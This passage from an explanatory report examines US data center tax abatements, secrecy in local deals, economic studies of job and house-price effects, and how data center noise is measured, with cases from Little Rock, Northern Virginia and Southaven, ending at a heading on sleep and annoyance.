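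If voters had rejected the ordinances in the referendum, Serverfarm could still have built the campus and paid the normal property tax, or come back with a better offer. Voters were choosing between a certain payment of about 35 percent of the normal tax and a chance at more. That chance looked better because the campus was already under construction. But residents told the Arkansas Advocate that the town needed jobs and school money after two factories had closed, and that a big company's promises were hard to rely on.

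### Little Rock's terms, and two newer deals

Little Rock has published an agreement in full. The City of Little Rock's *A Resolution to Authorize the Mayor to Execute a Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers a 300,000-square-foot data center at the city's port, with an investment of about $1 billion and about 50 jobs. The memorandum includes no penalty if the project creates fewer jobs.

Little Rock promised to support an abatement of at least 65 percent for 30 years on this building and any the company adds. A companion city resolution set the payment at 35 percent, the legal minimum. The city also agreed to cut its franchise fee on the project's electricity to 0.25 percent and its fees on water and sewer service to zero, and to cap standard permit fees at $200,000 per data center. It accepted bond ceilings of at least $10 billion for real property and $50 billion for personal property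 such as servers, and at least 30 years for building and equipping the site.

In return the company will pay the city $300,000 a year, plus $200,000 for each additional data center. It will also pay for the water and sewer connections, which keeps those costs away from other customers, but public money will pay for extending the road to the site.

The company's $300,000 payment is small compared with the abatement. If the normal tax on the project were 1 percent of its cost, or $10 million in the first year, the abatement would be worth $6.5 million and the payment would be less than 5 percent of that. The payment rises by only 2 percent every five years, so with inflation at 2 percent a year, it would lose more than a third of its buying power by the 30th year.

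The abatement reduces the income of the city, the county and the school district, but only the city receives the $300,000. State law entitles the school superintendent to ten days' notice of the meeting but not to a vote.

Little Rock has also limited what later boards can do. It agreed not to create special taxes or fees aimed at the project. If an act or omission by the city causes the company to lose the abatement on any part of its investment, the company can stop its annual payments and keep the abatement on the rest. Little Rock could not easily charge more once the buildings were up, as Prince William did. In July 2026, the city drafted an ordinance to refuse applications for hyperscale data centers (the largest type) until January 2027, but the draft exempted this facility.

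Counties newer to hosting data centers are still granting tax breaks. In October 2026, the commission of Lowndes County, Alabama, voted three to two to approve a 20-year abatement for a data center backed by the chipmaker Nvidia (Everett 2026, *Lowndes County Commission approves 20-year tax abatement for Nvidia-backed data center*). On the day Clarksville voted, Callaway County, Missouri, agreed that the AI infrastructure company Crusoe would contribute to services such as healthcare and law enforcement instead of paying personal property tax (Higgins 2026, *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*). Residents need to know how much tax such payments replace to judge whether they are a good deal.

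### How two counties bid each other down

Suppose two companies each plan one data center that would owe $10 million a year in local tax at the full rate. Two neighboring counties suit both companies equally well, and serving the buildings would cost either county almost nothing. Each county can keep its full rate or offer a deal that lowers the tax to $6 million a year.

| | County B keeps the full rate | County B offers the deal |
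|---|---|---|
| **County A keeps the full rate** | A gets $10 million, B gets $10 million | A gets nothing, B gets $12 million |
| **County A offers the deal** | A gets $12 million, B gets nothing | A gets $6 million, B gets $6 million |

If B keeps its full rate, A collects $12 million by cutting its own rate and $10 million by keeping it. If B cuts, A collects $6 million by cutting too and nothing by keeping its full rate. A therefore does better by cutting in either case. B's officials reason the same way, so both counties cut, and each collects $6 million instead of $10 million from the same two data centers that the companies would have built anyway.

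Counties can keep undercutting each other. If one asks for $5 million a year per project and its neighbor asks for $6 million, the first wins both projects and collects $10 million. In Arkansas, the 35 percent minimum would stop the bidding at $3.5 million per project, and the companies would keep $13 million a year that the counties could have collected. A legal minimum limits how far counties can undercut each other, but it also tends to become the standard offer, and Little Rock offered it from the start.

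The example depends on the two counties being interchangeable, and real counties rarely are. Companies have kept coming to Loudoun at a tax rate of $4.15 because they want to be near its existing cluster. A county can also charge more if it has power or suitable land that is scarce elsewhere. The example fits best where several places have cheap land, a willing utility and little else to distinguish them, as with many of the sites now competing for AI training.

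### Whether companies choose by tax cost

A county that refuses to discount its taxes may get nothing, because companies compare costs and the taxes are large. A company that installs $1 billion of servers and replaces them every five years buys $4 billion of equipment over 20 years. At 6 percent, the sales tax alone would be $240 million.

The company representatives JLARC interviewed all said that letting Virginia's tax exemption expire would hurt the state's ability to attract new data centers and keep existing ones. Most competing states have similar exemptions, and a company that weighs costs over 15 to 20 years already has to plan for Virginia's to end in 2035.

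Interviews are weak proof of this, though. The companies that answered benefit from the exemption, so they would probably call it vital whether it had decided their choice or only made it more profitable. The 90 percent take-up doesn't prove it either, since a company that would have come anyway will still claim the exemption.

Better evidence would come from a place that changed its tax while similar places did not. Prince William's rate increases are close to such a test, but they are too recent to show an effect on construction. Repealing Virginia's exemption would have been a much larger test, but the state chose to keep it.

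How much Virginia's exemption wastes depends on how many purchases would have been made in the state without it. If the exemption led to half of the purchases made in fiscal 2025, Virginia gave up about $800 million in tax revenue on purchases that would have happened anyway. If it led to a quarter of them, that loss was $1.2 billion.

The companies may well be telling the truth, but the exemptions may still be a bad deal for the states as a group. If Virginia alone charged 6 percent, some projects would probably go to a state that charged nothing, but most of them would still need a site somewhere in the country if every state charged 6 percent. State legislatures are competing with each other just as the two counties are.

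### Secrecy

Local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements before they negotiate, and Arkansas Advocate's *Understanding the data center boom and debate* (2026) lists the practice among the public's main complaints. Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting secrecy. Landowners will ask for a higher price if they know the buyer is a very rich company, and rivals can learn from a company's building plans.

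Little Rock's board approved its agreement at a special meeting without naming the company behind the project, which officials code-named Project Boar. The agreement was with Willowbend Capital LLC. White River Now reported that Willowbend had paid about $23 million for about 380 acres at the port, and linked the purchase to Google. Google had not confirmed its role, and officials declined to comment, citing nondisclosure agreements. By June 2026, Axios' *Fayetteville to weigh data center regulations* (2026) listed the project as Google's.

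Secrecy also weakens a city's bargaining position. In 2025 the city of Conway, about 30 miles from Little Rock, was pursuing a data center of the same size and price as Little Rock's, also for an unnamed company. Arkansas Business reported that the wording of the two cities' agreements matched. A second Arkansas Business article reported that state records list the same man as manager of the companies fronting both projects and a third in West Memphis, where the council approved a $10 billion payment agreement. *Two Arkansas cities chase data center 'gold'* (Shumate, 2025), a newspaper column, suggested that Little Rock and Conway might be bidding against each other. They may instead have been two sites for one company. If so, the company could see each city's offer, while neither city could be sure it had a rival.

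A published agreement does not always show how much tax revenue is being given up. Little Rock's agreement lists the company's exact annual payment but includes no estimate of the tax the city, the county and the schools will forgo. Companies in Arkansas must give the county assessor a copy of any such agreement signed since September 2023, with a description of the property it covers, but the law lets them leave out anything they believe in good faith is a trade secret.

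## What economic studies show about jobs and house prices

Supporters of tax agreements like Little Rock's expect them to bring jobs. In Virginia, JLARC estimated in 2024 that the data center industry supports 74,000 jobs each year, 59,000 of them in construction. Together the 74,000 jobs pay $5.5 billion a year, and the industry accounts for $9.1 billion of the state's GDP. Permanent data center staff hold only a small share of the jobs, since a typical building employs about 50 people.

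### How an input-output model counts jobs

JLARC's estimate comes from an input-output model, which starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry for each dollar of its own sales. The analyst enters new spending, such as a year of data center construction, and traces it from industry to industry. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) describes the resulting jobs as direct (on the project), indirect (at its suppliers) and induced (in the shops and clinics where those workers spend their pay).

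In symbols, x = Ax + d, where d is the new spending, A is the table, and x is each industry's total sales, which go partly to other industries and partly to final buyers. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix.

In a hypothetical two-industry example, a developer spends $100 million with local builders. The builders buy 30 cents of materials for every dollar they take in, and materials suppliers buy 20 cents' worth from each other for every dollar of their own sales. The suppliers therefore sell $30 million, then another $6 million, then $1.2 million, and so on, for a total of $37.5 million. If $1 million of sales supports five jobs in building and four in materials, the project supports 500 direct jobs and 150 indirect ones. The indirect jobs count as local only if the suppliers are local. JLARC thinks most construction spending probably stays in Virginia.

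The answer is a yearly rate, and it has roughly this form:

jobs this year = (construction spending this year × jobs per dollar) + (buildings in operation × jobs per building)

JLARC's total of 74,000 jobs includes 59,000 from construction and 15,000 from operations. If construction spending halved, the total would fall to 44,500. If building stopped, the 59,000 construction jobs would end as crews finished the projects under way. Ten years of building at the same pace would maintain those 59,000 jobs, not create 590,000, and would add operating jobs at the new buildings. For a single building, a construction crew averaging 1,000 people over 15 months would do 1,250 person-years of work, which 50 permanent staff would take 25 years to match.

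The total is also a gross figure. The model counts an electrician who would otherwise have wired a hospital as a data center job, because it cannot represent a shortage of electricians. If half the construction workers would have found other work in Virginia, the net gain from construction would be about half of JLARC's figure. The model also leaves out other uses of the land, illness from exhaust, lost sleep and higher power bills. JLARC covers energy costs, pollution and noise in other chapters but does not subtract them from the $9.1 billion.

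The industry's own job estimate is close to JLARC's, but its dollar figure is much higher. NVTC's *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output* summarizes a report for 2023 that the trade group commissioned. Output is much larger than GDP because it counts the same dollar each time one firm pays another. In the example above, $100 million of spending produces $137.5 million of output but cannot add more than $100 million to GDP. The similar job totals only weakly confirm each other because both come from the same kind of model.

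### Comparing host counties with others

Economists can also compare recorded employment growth in counties that got a data center with growth in counties that did not, a design known as difference-in-differences. *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) uses this design. According to Georgia Tech's account of the study, a data center's arrival raises employment by 3.5 percent, wages by 5 percent and household income by 2 percent, though rural counties see little spillover. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5 percent increase is 3,500 jobs, or 70 times the staff of a typical data center building.

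Companies choose counties with good prospects for their data centers, which makes the effect on jobs hard to isolate. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) studied 93 counties that got their first data center of more than 100,000 square feet between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of those data centers opened, private employment in these counties grew by 13.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in counties that never got one. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a 15 percent gain in jobs from data centers, but much of that growth was already happening.

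Bahar and Wright compared each host county with a synthetic control, a weighted average of similar-sized counties without data centers, weighted so that its past employment tracked the host's. Six years after the first opening, host counties had 4.2 percent more private jobs than their synthetic controls, or about 4,400 more in the median county. The sample excludes Northern Virginia because its large data centers opened too early to leave a usable period of earlier data.

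In those results, counties with a single large data center gained 5.8 percent, while counties with two or more gained only 2.5 percent. This is odd, because if the data centers caused the growth, counties with more of them should have gained more.

The same two economists have since revised their findings, using a sample of about 1,500 facilities and a better comparison group. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they compare places where a data center opened with the planned locations of 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, or 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host. Wages did not change.

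The new job figure appears to cover only those two sectors, so it does not directly contradict the 4,400, which covered all private employers. But the earlier version also reported a wage increase of about 3 percent as evidence that the local labor market had tightened. Without that increase, thousands of extra jobs are harder to believe. There are also few canceled projects, and places that lost one to local opposition or a power shortage may differ from places where projects went ahead.

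Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, deal with site selection differently. They use two instruments, which are factors meant to predict where data centers go but have no other link to local growth: a county's distance from long-haul fiber, and its 1980 share of the country's urban college-educated population. Each is multiplied by the growth of data center revenue abroad. Across about 3,130 counties from 1995 to 2020, a 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue went with 3.9 percent more jobs, with a 95 percent range of 1.7 to 6.1 percent. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent, with a range from a 0.5 percent loss to a 5.7 percent gain.

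The 1980 college share is the main predictor of data center revenue, with an estimated effect 40 times its standard error, compared with 8 times for fiber. This is a serious weakness because cities with many graduates in 1980 have since done well for other reasons too, and the method attributes some of that growth to data centers. That probably explains why the same paper estimates such a large effect, about 19 percent more employment, when it measures only whether a county has ever had a data center. A later version of *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* bases its instrument on fiber connections and still reports lasting job gains.

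By contrast, *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by Hicks, covers the 254 counties of Texas. Bahar and Wright report that it found no measurable effect on total employment, except perhaps in professional services near very large sites. But the study could have missed a real effect. Even Alvarez and colleagues' estimates, which use twelve times as many counties, have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, and a study that precise will usually miss any effect smaller than about 3 percent. In a county with 100,000 jobs, 3 percent is 3,000 jobs, so a gain of 200 or even 1,000 would usually go undetected.

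There is reasonably good evidence that host counties gain some jobs in data processing and, near the large cloud companies' own campuses, in telecommunications. The evidence for gains in the thousands depends heavily on which counties economists choose for comparison.

### Jobs per acre and per tax dollar

Data centers employ few people for the land they use. A data center employs three or four people per acre, compared with about 27 for a distribution center, assuming JLARC's staffing ratios and floor space equal to 40 percent of the lot for both.

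In Loudoun, at least, a data center pays more tax than a distribution center of the same size, though it employs fewer people. A 250,000-square-foot data center there pays about $7.2 million a year on its building and equipment. A distribution center of that size would employ about 385 people, 335 more than the data center. Even if the county assessed it at $390 a square foot, the average for Prince William's empty data center shells, its owner would owe about $785,000 a year in real property tax, plus some tax on shelving and vehicles. The county therefore gains about $6.4 million a year by choosing the data center, or roughly $19,000 for each job it forgoes. A county that had agreed to accept 35 percent of the normal tax would collect about $2.5 million from the same data center, and its gain per forgone job would be about $5,000.

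Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in fiscal 2023, or about $12,500 for each of JLARC's 74,000 jobs. That figure assumes the exemption brought in the whole industry. If it was responsible for a quarter of the jobs, the cost was about $50,000 per job per year.

*The Local Economic Effects of Data Centers*, a student research project by Hill, quotes two figures that allow a rough comparison with other industries. Good Jobs First, a group critical of subsidies, estimates that subsidies in Illinois cost about $1.4 million per data center job. The Upjohn Institute, which studies employment policy, estimates that ordinary business incentives cost about $200,000 per job they create. The true gap is probably wider than sevenfold, because the Illinois figure counts every job at the sites, including those that would have come without a subsidy.

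The cost of incentives also depends on who is building. Bahar and Wright found that incentives amount to about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale campuses, which companies such as Google and Meta build for their own use. In counties with colocation buildings, whose owners rent space to other firms, the share is 62 percent, and these counties show no gain in telecommunications jobs. Hyperscale campuses still employ few people for their cost. Meta's site in Papillion, Nebraska, has more than 300 operations jobs on an investment of over $2.5 billion, or about $8 million per permanent job, according to a magazine excerpt from Bahar and Wright.

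### House prices near data centers

Homes in Northern Virginia sell for more when they are closer to a data center, according to an analysis of 2023 sales in Fairfax, Loudoun and Prince William counties by Terry Clower and Keith Waters of George Mason University. The Schar School of Policy and Government's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) summarizes the study, which found the same pattern for detached houses, townhouses and condos. Local governments elsewhere now cite the study. The City of Linn Valley's *Will this hurt my property value* tells residents that the best available studies do not find lower home values near data centers.

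Location may fully explain why homes near data centers are worth more, since good locations attract both. Data centers in Northern Virginia cluster around Dulles Airport and Interstate 66, close to jobs, roads and reliable utilities, which home buyers also pay for. Across counties, the median home is worth $431,750 where there are many data centers and $174,500 where there are none, according to the National Association of Realtors' *There's No Single Data Center Effect on Housing Markets, NAR Report Finds* (2026), but the association warns that this is only a correlation.

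Clower and Waters tried to account for location. Davis reports in *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers*, a newspaper column that a data center company helps to fund, that their model used 13 factors, including distance to Metro stations and industrial land, and explained 87 percent of the variation in prices. Even so, a model can predict prices very well from floor area and bedrooms and still misestimate the effect of data centers if it omits something that buyers like and that tends to be near them. Clower also told Davis that Northern Virginia's housing shortage might mask effects.

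Clower and Waters (2025) ran a similar model in a second study, *Residential Property Value Impacts of Proximity to Electric Substations*, using 10,727 home sales in Fairfax County. Prices fell by about $17,900 for each mile away from a substation. The two economists point out that substations stand where businesses and services use a lot of power, and they do not suggest that buyers pay extra to live near transformers. Data centers stand in such places too, so a similar price pattern around them is not evidence that they are harmless.

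The substation study also reports sales counts and standard errors by distance, which can be used to calculate its statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real effect. The average home in the sample sold for about $711,000. The last column below is 2.8 times the standard error, the size of loss the study would detect about four times in five.

| Distance from substation | Sales | Estimated price difference | 95 percent range | Loss it would usually detect |
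|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ¼ mile | 375 | +$11,400 | −$2,100 to +$24,800 | $19,200 (2.7%) |
| Within 1,000 feet | 213 | +$9,500 | −$8,100 to +$27,200 | $25,200 (3.5%) |
| Within 500 feet | 44 | +$14,200 | −$24,600 to +$53,000 | $55,500 (7.8%) |
| Within 300 feet | 12 | +$34,400 | −$38,800 to +$107,600 | $104,500 (14.7%) |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, and Clower and Waters conclude that substations have no systematic negative effect. Twelve sales are too few to support that conclusion for the nearest homes, because the study would miss a real loss of $50,000 about three times in four. The range for homes within 1,000 feet is narrower and seems to rule out a loss of more than about $8,000. But these ranges account only for chance, and they assume that the model has separated the substation's effect from that of its good location, which the mile-by-mile result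 gives reason to doubt.

There is even less data on the best-known noise dispute in Prince William County. Residents of the Great Oak subdivision began complaining about an Amazon data center in 2022. Davis cites figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that show prices there falling 7 percent in the year to June 2024 and rising 18 percent the next year. Seven homes sold in the first year. If individual sales vary by 10 percent around the average, comparing two years with seven sales each could reliably detect only a change of about 15 percent or more. A reader commented under the column that none of the 30 or so homes closest to the data centers had sold in three years, which, if true, means the figures exclude the most relevant homes.

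### Why averages differ

Including home sales from a wider circle around a data center gives a study more data but dilutes any effect on the nearest homes. A circle with a radius of 1.5 miles covers 63 times the area of one with a radius of 1,000 feet, so if homes are evenly spread, only 1.6 percent of those in the larger circle are within 1,000 feet of the data center. If those homes lost 10 percent of their value and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.16 percent, too small for any study of house prices to detect.

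*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, a Princeton thesis (Liu, 2026), compares homes in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a new data center with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after it opened. Across sites of all sizes, the average effect on prices was close to zero. Small sites had no detectable effect, but prices fell by 1.3 to 1.8 percent near mid-size and large ones. Rents also fell near the larger sites, which suggests that people found the area a worse place to live and were not just worried about resale. A loss of 1.5 percent across the whole 1.5-mile circle is too big to come from the nearest streets alone, because homes there would have had to lose almost all their value. Part of the cause must therefore be something that reaches further than the data center's hum, such as construction traffic or new power lines.

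The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) describes a national study that found a larger loss, 6.8 percent near hyperscale sites, fading out beyond about 14 kilometers. The study found little sign of the same effect near other large data centers. If the effect does reach 14 kilometers, many of Liu's comparison homes, which were 8 to 16 kilometers away, were losing value too, and Liu's estimate is too small. But 14 kilometers is a long way for a building to affect anyone's enjoyment of a house, so the result may partly reflect hyperscale companies' preference for cheap, remote land, where prices might have lagged anyway.

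Studies of whole counties, by contrast, find that home prices rise. Bahar and Wright's revised estimate is an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Alvarez and colleagues also found an increase, which held when they compared counties within the same state. But the estimate from their yes-or-no measure is again too large to believe. It adds 77 percentage points to price growth from 1995 to 2020, when the average county's prices roughly doubled.

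Data centers can raise house prices across a county while lowering the value of homes near the site relative to the rest. Suppose data center revenue saves each homeowner $1,000 a year in tax, and buyers expect the saving to last. At a 5 percent discount rate, the saving adds about $20,000 to the price of every house in the county, or 2.8 percent on a $711,000 home. Comparing homes near a data center with those 5 to 10 miles away cancels out this gain and leaves only the local harm, because many of the farther homes are in the same county and get the same saving. A home near a large site could lose 1.5 percent relative to the rest of the county and still be worth more than if the county had no data centers.

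Demand for data center land can also distort average house prices. Some rural property in Northern Virginia that once sold for tens of thousands of dollars an acre can now fetch more than $3 million, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land*. At $3 million an acre, a builder putting up four houses would have to recover $750,000 from each for the land alone, so builders lose out to data center developers. An old house on a lot that the county might rezone can also sell for the value of its land. Average house prices then include that sale, even though the buyer paid for the land rather than a home.

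A Realtor.com analysis, reported in Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate*, found a 1 percent rise in nearby prices in the first year and none by the second. Better evidence on the nearest homes will be hard to get, because companies are moving to less populated places. In the same analysis, the typical large data center of 2026 has 32 housing units per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017. At 32 units per square mile, a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet contains about four homes. If one home in 20 sells each year, one of those four will sell about every five years.

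## What sound measurements show about noise

Price studies show little about the homes closest to a data center, because so few of them sell. A sound meter works at any house on any night, but hardly anyone has taken a careful set of readings. Engineers can explain where the noise comes from and how it travels, but the evidence of how loud it is outside a particular bedroom is usually a resident's meter, an official's visit or a few days of monitoring.

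### Where the hum comes from

The cooling system's fans, on the roof and in the chillers and cooling towers, make most of the noise and run as long as the servers do. Each blade pushes a pulse of air as it passes a fixed point, and a steady run of pulses makes a tone:

tone in hertz = blades × revolutions per minute ÷ 60

Neighbors of the Atlas Power data center near Williston, North Dakota, sued over its noise in 2023. According to *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026), a noise consultancy analyzed broadcast audio from the site and found a dominant tone at 118 hertz (cycles per second), more than an octave below middle C. The consultants suggested a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute, which would produce that tone (6 × 1,180 ÷ 60 = 118). An eight-blade fan turning 885 times a minute would produce the same tone, so this is only a good guess. The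 consultants could not tell from the recording how loud the tone was at anyone's house.

Transformers hum at 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the American grid, because the changing magnetic field makes their steel cores expand and contract. Gas turbines add a whine and a rumble at the few sites that run on them. AI data centers work near full load most of the time, so their cooling systems slow down less at night than those at older sites.

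### How sound falls with distance

The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. An increase of 3 dB means double the energy, so two identical fans are only 3 dB louder than one.

A sound study for a data center proposed in Fairfax County, the *Chantilly Premier Preliminary Sound Modeling Report* (2023), lists 115 exhaust fans on the roof, each with a sound power of 91 dB(A) at full speed. (Sound power is what the machine emits, whatever the distance, and the "A" is explained below.) Together the fans emit about 112 dB(A). As sound spreads out from a compact source over open ground, its level at a distance of r meters is roughly

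level = sound power − 20 × log₁₀(r) − 8

so each doubling of the distance takes off 6 dB. The study assumes that the fans slow to 83 percent of full speed at night, which takes 4 dB off each.

| Distance | All fans at full speed | All fans at night speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m (330 feet) | 64 dB(A) | 60 dB(A) |
| 200 m (660 feet) | 58 dB(A) | 54 dB(A) |
| 400 m (1,300 feet) | 52 dB(A) | 48 dB(A) |
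| 800 m (2,600 feet) | 46 dB(A) | 42 dB(A) |

Actual levels would probably be lower, because the fans point upward and the edge of the roof shields the ground nearby.

Terrain and weather can affect noise more than the formula suggests. Buxton (2026), in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, simulated a 100 Hz sound spreading from a site under construction in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. Hillsides facing the site got more noise than simple spreading predicts, and ground behind a ridge got far less. On a clear night, when warm air lies over cool ground, the air bends sound back down and adds 2 to 3 dB in places. Trees probably reduce the noise very little, since a 100 Hz wave is 3.4 meters long, far larger than a leaf or twig. Buxton assumed the loudness of the source, so the model shows how noise varies around the site but not its actual level.

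Low tones also carry farther because air absorbs little of their energy and they bend around walls and earth banks that block higher sounds.

### Why a site can meet its limit and still hum

Most noise limits use the A-weighted scale, dB(A), which discounts low pitches because people hear them less well. The C-weighted scale, dB(C), hardly discounts them. Houses also block low sounds poorly. The last column below comes from Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), a memo by the county's consultant, and assumes a wood-frame house with its windows open about two inches.

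| Pitch | Discount in dB(A) | Discount in dB(C) | Sound the house blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 Hz | 39 dB | 3 dB | 11 dB |
| 63 Hz | 26 dB | 1 dB | 15 dB |
| 125 Hz | 16 dB | 0 dB | 19 dB |
| 500 Hz | 3 dB | 0 dB | 23 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 dB | 0 dB | 25 dB |

If nearly all of a site's sound is a tone close to 125 Hz, a 55 dB(A) limit lets the tone reach 71 dB outside, and about 52 dB of it gets into the bedroom. At 1,000 Hz, the same limit would hold the tone to 55 dB outside and 30 dB inside. Part of that difference is justified because ears are less sensitive to low tones. But even in dB(A), which adjusts for that, the low tone comes to 36 in the bedroom, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends less than 30 for sleep.

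Under the German standard DIN 45680, dB(A) alone is not an adequate measure if the dB(C) reading exceeds the dB(A) reading by about 20 dB. This quick test works best on deep rumble. A pure 118 Hz tone would show a gap of only about 16 dB, which is one reason Bray and Dominici want detailed analysis of pitch at every site.

Constant noise is also harder to live with than noise that stops. Planners often use a day-night average, which adds 10 dB to sound levels at night. A steady 55 dB(A), which Prince William's old night limit allowed, gives a day-night average of 62, and Nelson Acoustics estimates that moderate low-frequency noise makes the effect equivalent to 65. American standards treat anything above 55 as incompatible with suburban homes. At 65, Nelson Acoustics forecasts that 25 percent of suburban residents would be highly annoyed in the long run, and 40 percent while the noise was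 new. In rural areas, the forecasts are 40 and 55 percent. The method has its best record with traffic noise, so the forecasts for data centers are extrapolations.

### What readings exist

Bray and Dominici, biostatisticians at Harvard, searched scientific databases up to July 2026, then council records, court filings, company publications and news archives. They included every named large data center for which they found a published sound level or description of pitch, and graded each figure by its origin.

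| Grade | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer-reviewed study with calibrated top-class meters and published spectra | None |
| 2 | Government, regulatory or legal record | Federal complaint over Southaven, Mississippi |
| 3 | Consultant's report with calibrated meters | Microsoft site near Sydney |
| 4 | Journalism that reports measurements | Vantage campus in Sterling, Virginia |
| 5 | Residents' uncalibrated readings | Great Oak, Virginia |

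No sound measurement met the top grade, but a survey of Microsoft's Australian site came closest. Microsoft had to commission it as a condition of planning approval. Consultants measured 75 to 77 dB(A) one meter from a generator under test and 52 to 58 dB(A) at 20 to 60 meters. They could not isolate the plant's sound at the nearest homes because traffic and other industry drowned it out.

The grades are based on a number's source, not its accuracy, so a number alleged in a lawsuit gets grade 2 regardless of how the plaintiffs measured it.

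The published readings run from 39 to above 70 dB(A). Bray and Dominici warn against pooling them or treating that range as what neighbors typically hear, because some come from beside a machine, some from property lines and some from homes, and they were taken with different meters over different lengths of time. By the distance formula, moving the same sound meter from 30 to about 1,060 meters from the source would lower its reading by 31 dB. The same caution applies to the range of 40 to 59 dB(A) that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give for community exposure.

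Data center noise is usually measured because somebody complained, so the record includes few quiet sites. It also includes almost no Google, Meta or Oracle sites. The measured sites differ less in pitch than in loudness. People who analyzed the sound nearly always found a continuous low tone, most often between 70 and 140 Hz. The exception was a CyrusOne site in Chandler, Arizona, with a tone between 630 and 1,000 Hz.

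### Great Oak, before and after new fans

Great Oak, the subdivision beside an Amazon data center in Prince William County, has the longest documented noise record. Reported night levels reached 65 dB(A), and one evening reading in 2022 was 69.4 dB(A). Amazon then retrofitted the fans, at a cost residents estimated at about $30 million. Levels fell by about 10 dB, from roughly 58–65 dB(A) to 48–55 dB(A). That cut the sound energy by about 90%, and most listeners would judge the result half as loud.

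Nine months after the Prince William Times reported Amazon's noise reduction, Carlos Yanes told The Washington Post that the fans still kept him awake (*As data centers expand in Northern Virginia, some are noisy neighbors*, 2024). His house is about 600 feet from the building, and he said the noise had largely driven his family out of the upstairs rooms.

In late April 2025 the county's consultant, David Nelson, ran two sound meters in the neighborhood for several days. Nelson (2025) found in *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* that a single reading could not separate the data center's noise from traffic noise. The dB(A) level was almost identical at both meters and rose and fell with the traffic. The dB(C) level was higher at some houses than at others, which Nelson took as a sign of low-frequency noise from the data center, adding perhaps 2 to 4 dB to the background. A 55 Hz tone was present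 at every location and every hour, averaging 51 dB outdoors and an estimated 39 dB indoors, where people could probably hear it.

The low-frequency part met the limits Nelson was then proposing to the county. A much stronger 90 Hz tone, sometimes above 60 dB, began before 3 a.m. on weekdays, and Nelson had heard that it came from a commuter rail yard.

For comparison, Nelson (2025, *Bonneville Ln Sound Monitoring*) recorded overnight on Bonneville Lane, a street with no data center or industry nearby. He found the same daily pattern and the same mix of engine and tire noise as at Great Oak, and the highest dB(C) level of all the night samples. A high dB(C) reading is therefore weak evidence that a data center caused it.

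This is the best evidence on Great Oak, and Bray and Dominici's table omits it, although it would probably earn grade 3. It covers a mild week in April, when cooling equipment works less hard than in July, and it came after the retrofit, so it doesn't show how loud the site was in 2022. It also doesn't prove that residents imagined the hum. People can pick out a steady sound that a meter can't distinguish from background noise, and Nelson suggested that years of louder noise might have made these neighbors quicker to notice it.

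### Sterling and Southaven

Vantage's VA2 campus in Sterling, Loudoun County, runs on gas turbines. A county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at a residential property line there, below the 55 dB(A) limit, though residents report a hum and vibration. Loudoun has never issued the campus a noise violation, according to the opinion column *The thousand-dollar line* (Turner, 2026).

Both the county and the residents could be right. By Nelson Acoustics' method, a steady 51 to 53 dB(A) equals a day-night average of 58 to 60, which is too loud for a suburban street under the American standards. A constant sound would have to stay at or below about 48 dB(A) to meet them. But these readings come from a visit, and Bray and Dominici list no dB(C) figure or spectrum for the site, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sound was low-pitched.

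In Southaven, Mississippi, the AI company xAI runs a turbine plant that supplies its data centers in the Memphis area. A federal class action filed in June 2026 alleges noise above 70 dB(A) at residential property lines. Residents also measured levels in the 70s. The mayor's readings ranged from 39 to 70 dB(A). After xAI made changes, he said it complied with the city's requests. A television station's spot checks ranged from 42 to 65 dB(A), but residents dispute that the problem is over. Nobody has published the time, place and wind direction for all these readings together, so the readings don't show how much the changes helped.

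### Two readings in Ashburn

Ngata, Bashir, Westerlaken and colleagues (2025) made the only published comparison of noise in a neighborhood near a Loudoun data center with noise in one farther away. In *The Cloud Next Door*, they report two phone-app readings, 22.3 dB two miles from a data center in Ashburn and 28.0 dB in a residential area 200 feet from one. They call the tests preliminary.

The strongest criticism comes from dos Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*, a paper that argues against applying foreign evidence to Brazil. The two figures are time-weighted averages, a workplace measure that spreads the sound over an eight-hour shift:

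time-weighted average = average level during the recording + 10 × log₁₀(minutes recorded ÷ 480)

A 15-minute recording therefore reads 15 dB below the actual sound level. This would explain why both figures are implausibly low, since even the higher one, 28 dB, is quieter than the WHO's guideline for a bedroom. If both recordings lasted 15 minutes, the real levels were about 37 and 43 dB.

Ngata and colleagues do not report how long they recorded at either place. If they recorded for 4 minutes at the distant site and 15 at the near one, the formula alone would produce the entire 5.7 dB difference between the two. The street near the data center may be louder, but this result is no real evidence that it is. Bray and Dominici propose recording for at least 72 hours per site, with meters inside and outside the same bedroom and another at a control location.

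### What is known about sleep and annoyance

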